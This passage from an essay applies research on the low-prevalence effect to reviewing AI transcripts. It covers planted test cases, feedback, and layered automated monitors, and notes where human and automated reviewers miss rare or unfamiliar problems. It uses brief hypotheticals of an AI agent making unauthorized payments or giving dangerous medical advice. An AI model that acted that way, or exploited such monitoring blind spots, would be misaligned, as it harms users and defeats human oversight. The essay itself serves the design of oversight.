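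But the method depends on the user being unhappy. The judges found some problems that users seemed not to have noticed, but only in conversations where something else had already lowered the user's mood. If a chatbot tells someone with carbon monoxide poisoning to go back to bed, that person may thank it and log off. A company that relied on users' reactions would still need to check a random sample of the conversations that ended happily.

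### Why reviewers miss what they rarely see

Real reviewers don't recognize every problem they read, and they miss a larger share when problems are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching visual displays missed 7% of targets when 50% of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

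In the payment sessions, 1 transcript in 100 contains a problem. If reviewers missed problems as often as Wolfe's searchers missed their targets, they would catch seven of the ten problems expected there.

The figures for rarer targets are worse. In Airport Scanner, a smartphone game, players look for illegal items in X-ray images of luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, a group that included 30 of the game's 78 illegal items. The gap is very large, even though players are not professional screeners and some of the rare items may have been harder to recognize.

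The game also suggests that the frequency of each particular item matters, as well as the overall frequency of items. Reviewers of payment sessions might see a problem in 1 of every 100 transcripts and still be bad at catching a kind of problem that appears in 1 of every 10,000. If reviewers caught only 27% of the problems in chats, and the true rate were 1 in 1,000, then 1,000 random checks would find no problems about 76% of the time, compared with 37% if reviewers caught every problem.

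A leading explanation involves two thresholds. The quitting threshold determines how long someone searches before deciding that nothing is there. The identification threshold determines how much evidence they need before calling something a target. When targets are rare, people tend to search for less time and demand more evidence.

A searcher with limited time is partly right to quit sooner when there is probably nothing to find, because another second of searching is worth less. People did oversample the rare one-star reviews, but they had a chart to remind them of those reviews, while a searcher has no reminder of a target that hasn't appeared for an hour.

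Quitting early can't explain every miss, because someone who watches a continuously changing display has no separate searches to quit. That job is more like supervising a working AI agent than reading transcripts afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of search in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*. As the title indicates, they attribute the misses to activation thresholds, roughly how strongly something must resemble a target before it gets a closer look.

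The evidence for a change in the identification threshold is extensive. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that no target was present, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because larger studies tended to find smaller shifts. Few of the studies tested prevalence below 1%, where most problems with AI systems presumably lie.

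Such a shift can be right given the credence but wrong given the stakes. Suppose, for example, that a reviewer rates how suspicious each transcript seems overall. The ratings of harmless transcripts follow a bell curve, and the ratings of bad transcripts follow the same curve moved up by two standard deviations. The reviewer flags every transcript rated above some threshold.

| Share of transcripts that are bad | Harm of a miss compared with a false alarm | Bad transcripts missed at the best level | Harmless transcripts flagged |
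|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 16% | 16% |
| 1% | Equal | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 times as great | 16% | 16% |

In the second row, the reviewer who makes the fewest mistakes overall misses nine bad transcripts in ten. In the third row, bad transcripts are just as rare, but a miss does 99 times as much harm. The best level of suspicion is then the same as when half the transcripts were bad. That level produces about 157 false alarms in 1,000 payment sessions, which may be acceptable, but the same rate in 900,000 chats would produce more than 140,000.

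### Slips of the hand

In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff offer a rival account that makes the problem look easier to fix. They argue that many misses come from answering too quickly. After a long run of displays without a target, people get into the habit of pressing the "absent" button, and sometimes press it just before realizing they have seen a target. People could catch these mistakes when Fleck and Mitroff let them correct their last answer.

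An undo button would let a transcript reviewer correct slips of this kind and is easy to add, but such slips can't account for all the misses. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 people searching for rare letters. Without any help, the searchers missed 32% of the targets, and in more than half of those cases they had never looked directly at the target. In an earlier experiment, making people wait before answering did not eliminate the effect.

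Radiologists have time to reconsider, yet they seem to be affected too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 examinations with cancer and 50 without into an urban hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, so the researchers could compare readings of the same images at low and high prevalence. Becker and colleagues cite this kind of work as evidence that trained radiologists are susceptible to the effect.

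### Helping reviewers notice rare problems

Many obvious remedies have failed. According to Becker and colleagues, it doesn't help to show searchers in real time which parts of the display they haven't looked at yet, or to split the display in two and show one half at a time. Filming people while they search improves their overall performance, but the gap between rare and common targets remains. Studies disagree about whether a second reader narrows the gap.

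Changing the question works better. Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, rather than say whether a target was present, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. But people then pick something from every display, including the great majority with no target. When Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step, in which people said whether the item they had picked really was a target, the effect came back at that step.

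A company could still use similarity search in the early stages of review. It could give each reviewer 20 transcripts and ask which one most deserves a closer look. This would send exactly 5% forward, however rare the problems are. Reviewers would eventually have to decide whether each of those transcripts contains a real problem, and for that they would need help other than similarity search.

Planted cases are the most practical help so far. Airports in many countries already use them. A system called Threat Image Projection adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag, and tells the screener it was planted as soon as they spot it. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take extra training. Airports that adopted the system detected more threats than those that did not, but performance data are classified, so it is hard to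 know how well the system works or which settings matter.

Becker and colleagues tested the idea in the laboratory. In one experiment, students searched for a T among shapes like an L, and only 10% of the displays contained a T. The researchers then mixed 50 extra displays containing a T into 250 ordinary ones and circled the target after each extra display. As a result, people found more of the ordinary targets, with no increase in false alarms. Planted targets raised the share that people found from 68.0% to 75.6% in the eye-tracking experiment, and from 68.7% to 74.4% in a further experiment with 81 people.

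These gains are useful but modest, and they go mainly to targets like the planted ones. When people searched for both T and O and the researchers planted only one letter, there was no gain for the other. In the experiment with 81 people, 80% of the planted targets were one letter. The share found rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for that letter. It rose from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, an increase that could be chance.

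The eye movements help explain why. When there were planted targets, people looked first at items resembling the letter that the researchers planted most often, but they did not look at more items. Planting seems to work mostly by making one kind of target appear more common, which draws attention to it.

For a company reviewing transcripts, this means planting known problems mainly helps reviewers find more known problems. If every planted transcript shows an AI agent making an unauthorized payment, reviewers may get better at spotting unauthorized payments but no better at noticing dangerous medical advice. Planting a wider range of problems might help them find a wider range of real ones, since people can also search for a general category such as weapons. Becker and colleagues say this needs more research.

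Planted cases also measure how often reviewers miss bad transcripts. Suppose the company plants 50 among its 1,000 random checks and reviewers catch 35. Their detection rate is about 70%. If 1 in 1,000 real transcripts is bad, the chance that reviewers find none of them rises from 37% to 50%. The company should treat 70% as optimistic for problems unlike the planted ones, as the analysts in the Air France search treated their 90% detection rate as a maximum.

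In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, people shifted further towards answering "absent" when they were told after every search whether they had been right. Nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn from it how rare targets are. Becker's experiments gave feedback only on the planted targets, where it seemed to help. A company would probably do best to do the same, telling reviewers promptly about planted problems they missed but not congratulating them on each harmless transcript they cleared.

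False feedback can also help people find more targets, as Schwark and colleagues showed by telling searchers they had missed targets when there had been none. When Kunar and colleagues exaggerated how many cancers people had missed in mammograms, people became too ready to report cancer. A company that misled its reviewers this way would probably soon lose their trust, and it would corrupt the frequency estimates it relies on them to provide.

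Offering rewards is a more honest alternative. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the low-prevalence effect. A reward makes finding a rare target more valuable without raising the searcher's credence that one is present.

### Automated review in layers

Companies increasingly use AI models to do the first reading, which changes how an oversight budget can be divided because software can look at everything. OpenAI had such a system for its internal coding agents by March 2026. A version of GPT-5.4 Thinking read each session after it ended, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and passed suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*).

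By October 2026 the system had several layers, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists in order. Layer 0 uses activation probes to look for warning signs in a model's internal activations. Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer, layer 2 is an agent that investigates, and layer 3 is a further automated investigation. People respond after that, and OpenAI says it wants them to intervene before an incident escalates.

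Such an order makes sense because a quick check can cover every session, while a thorough investigation can cover only a few. The software for nuclear risks divides its effort in a similar way. At the invented company, every chat would get at least a quick check.

An automated reviewer is still useful only to the extent that it detects bad transcripts. Suppose the company uses one automated reviewer to choose all 10,000 transcripts for its staff. Since almost all of the million transcripts are harmless, the reviewer can flag only about 1% of the harmless ones. If its scores separate bad transcripts from harmless ones by two standard deviations, as in the earlier example, it will miss 63% of the bad ones. If the separation is four standard deviations, it will miss about 5%.

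An automated reviewer that reads each transcript separately doesn't become less alert after a long run of harmless ones. But a limited budget for human review has a similar effect, because engineers have to set the threshold for flagging a transcript high enough to keep the number of flags manageable. Hiring more staff would let the engineers lower that threshold. With 50,000 human reviews instead of 10,000, the automated reviewer with a separation of two standard deviations could flag 5% of the harmless transcripts and would miss 36% of the bad ones.

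These averages also hide differences between kinds of problem. A reviewer might separate unauthorized payments from ordinary ones very well but be unable to separate dangerous medical advice from good advice. Tests on known problems can reveal that weakness only if someone has thought to include medical advice.

OpenAI's list of ways to evaluate its monitoring includes both kinds of check. Tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks can measure detection of known problems, much as planted cases do. The list also includes red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for weaknesses, and audits of current internal traffic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly distinguishes between fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behavior.

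An audit of ordinary traffic can reveal a kind of problem that nobody listed, provided the auditors read some randomly chosen sessions regardless of how the automated layers rated them. For the invented company, that would mean sending 1,000 random chats straight to its staff. If the staff found a problem in a chat that the automated reviewer had passed as harmless, the engineers would have an example of what the reviewer misses.
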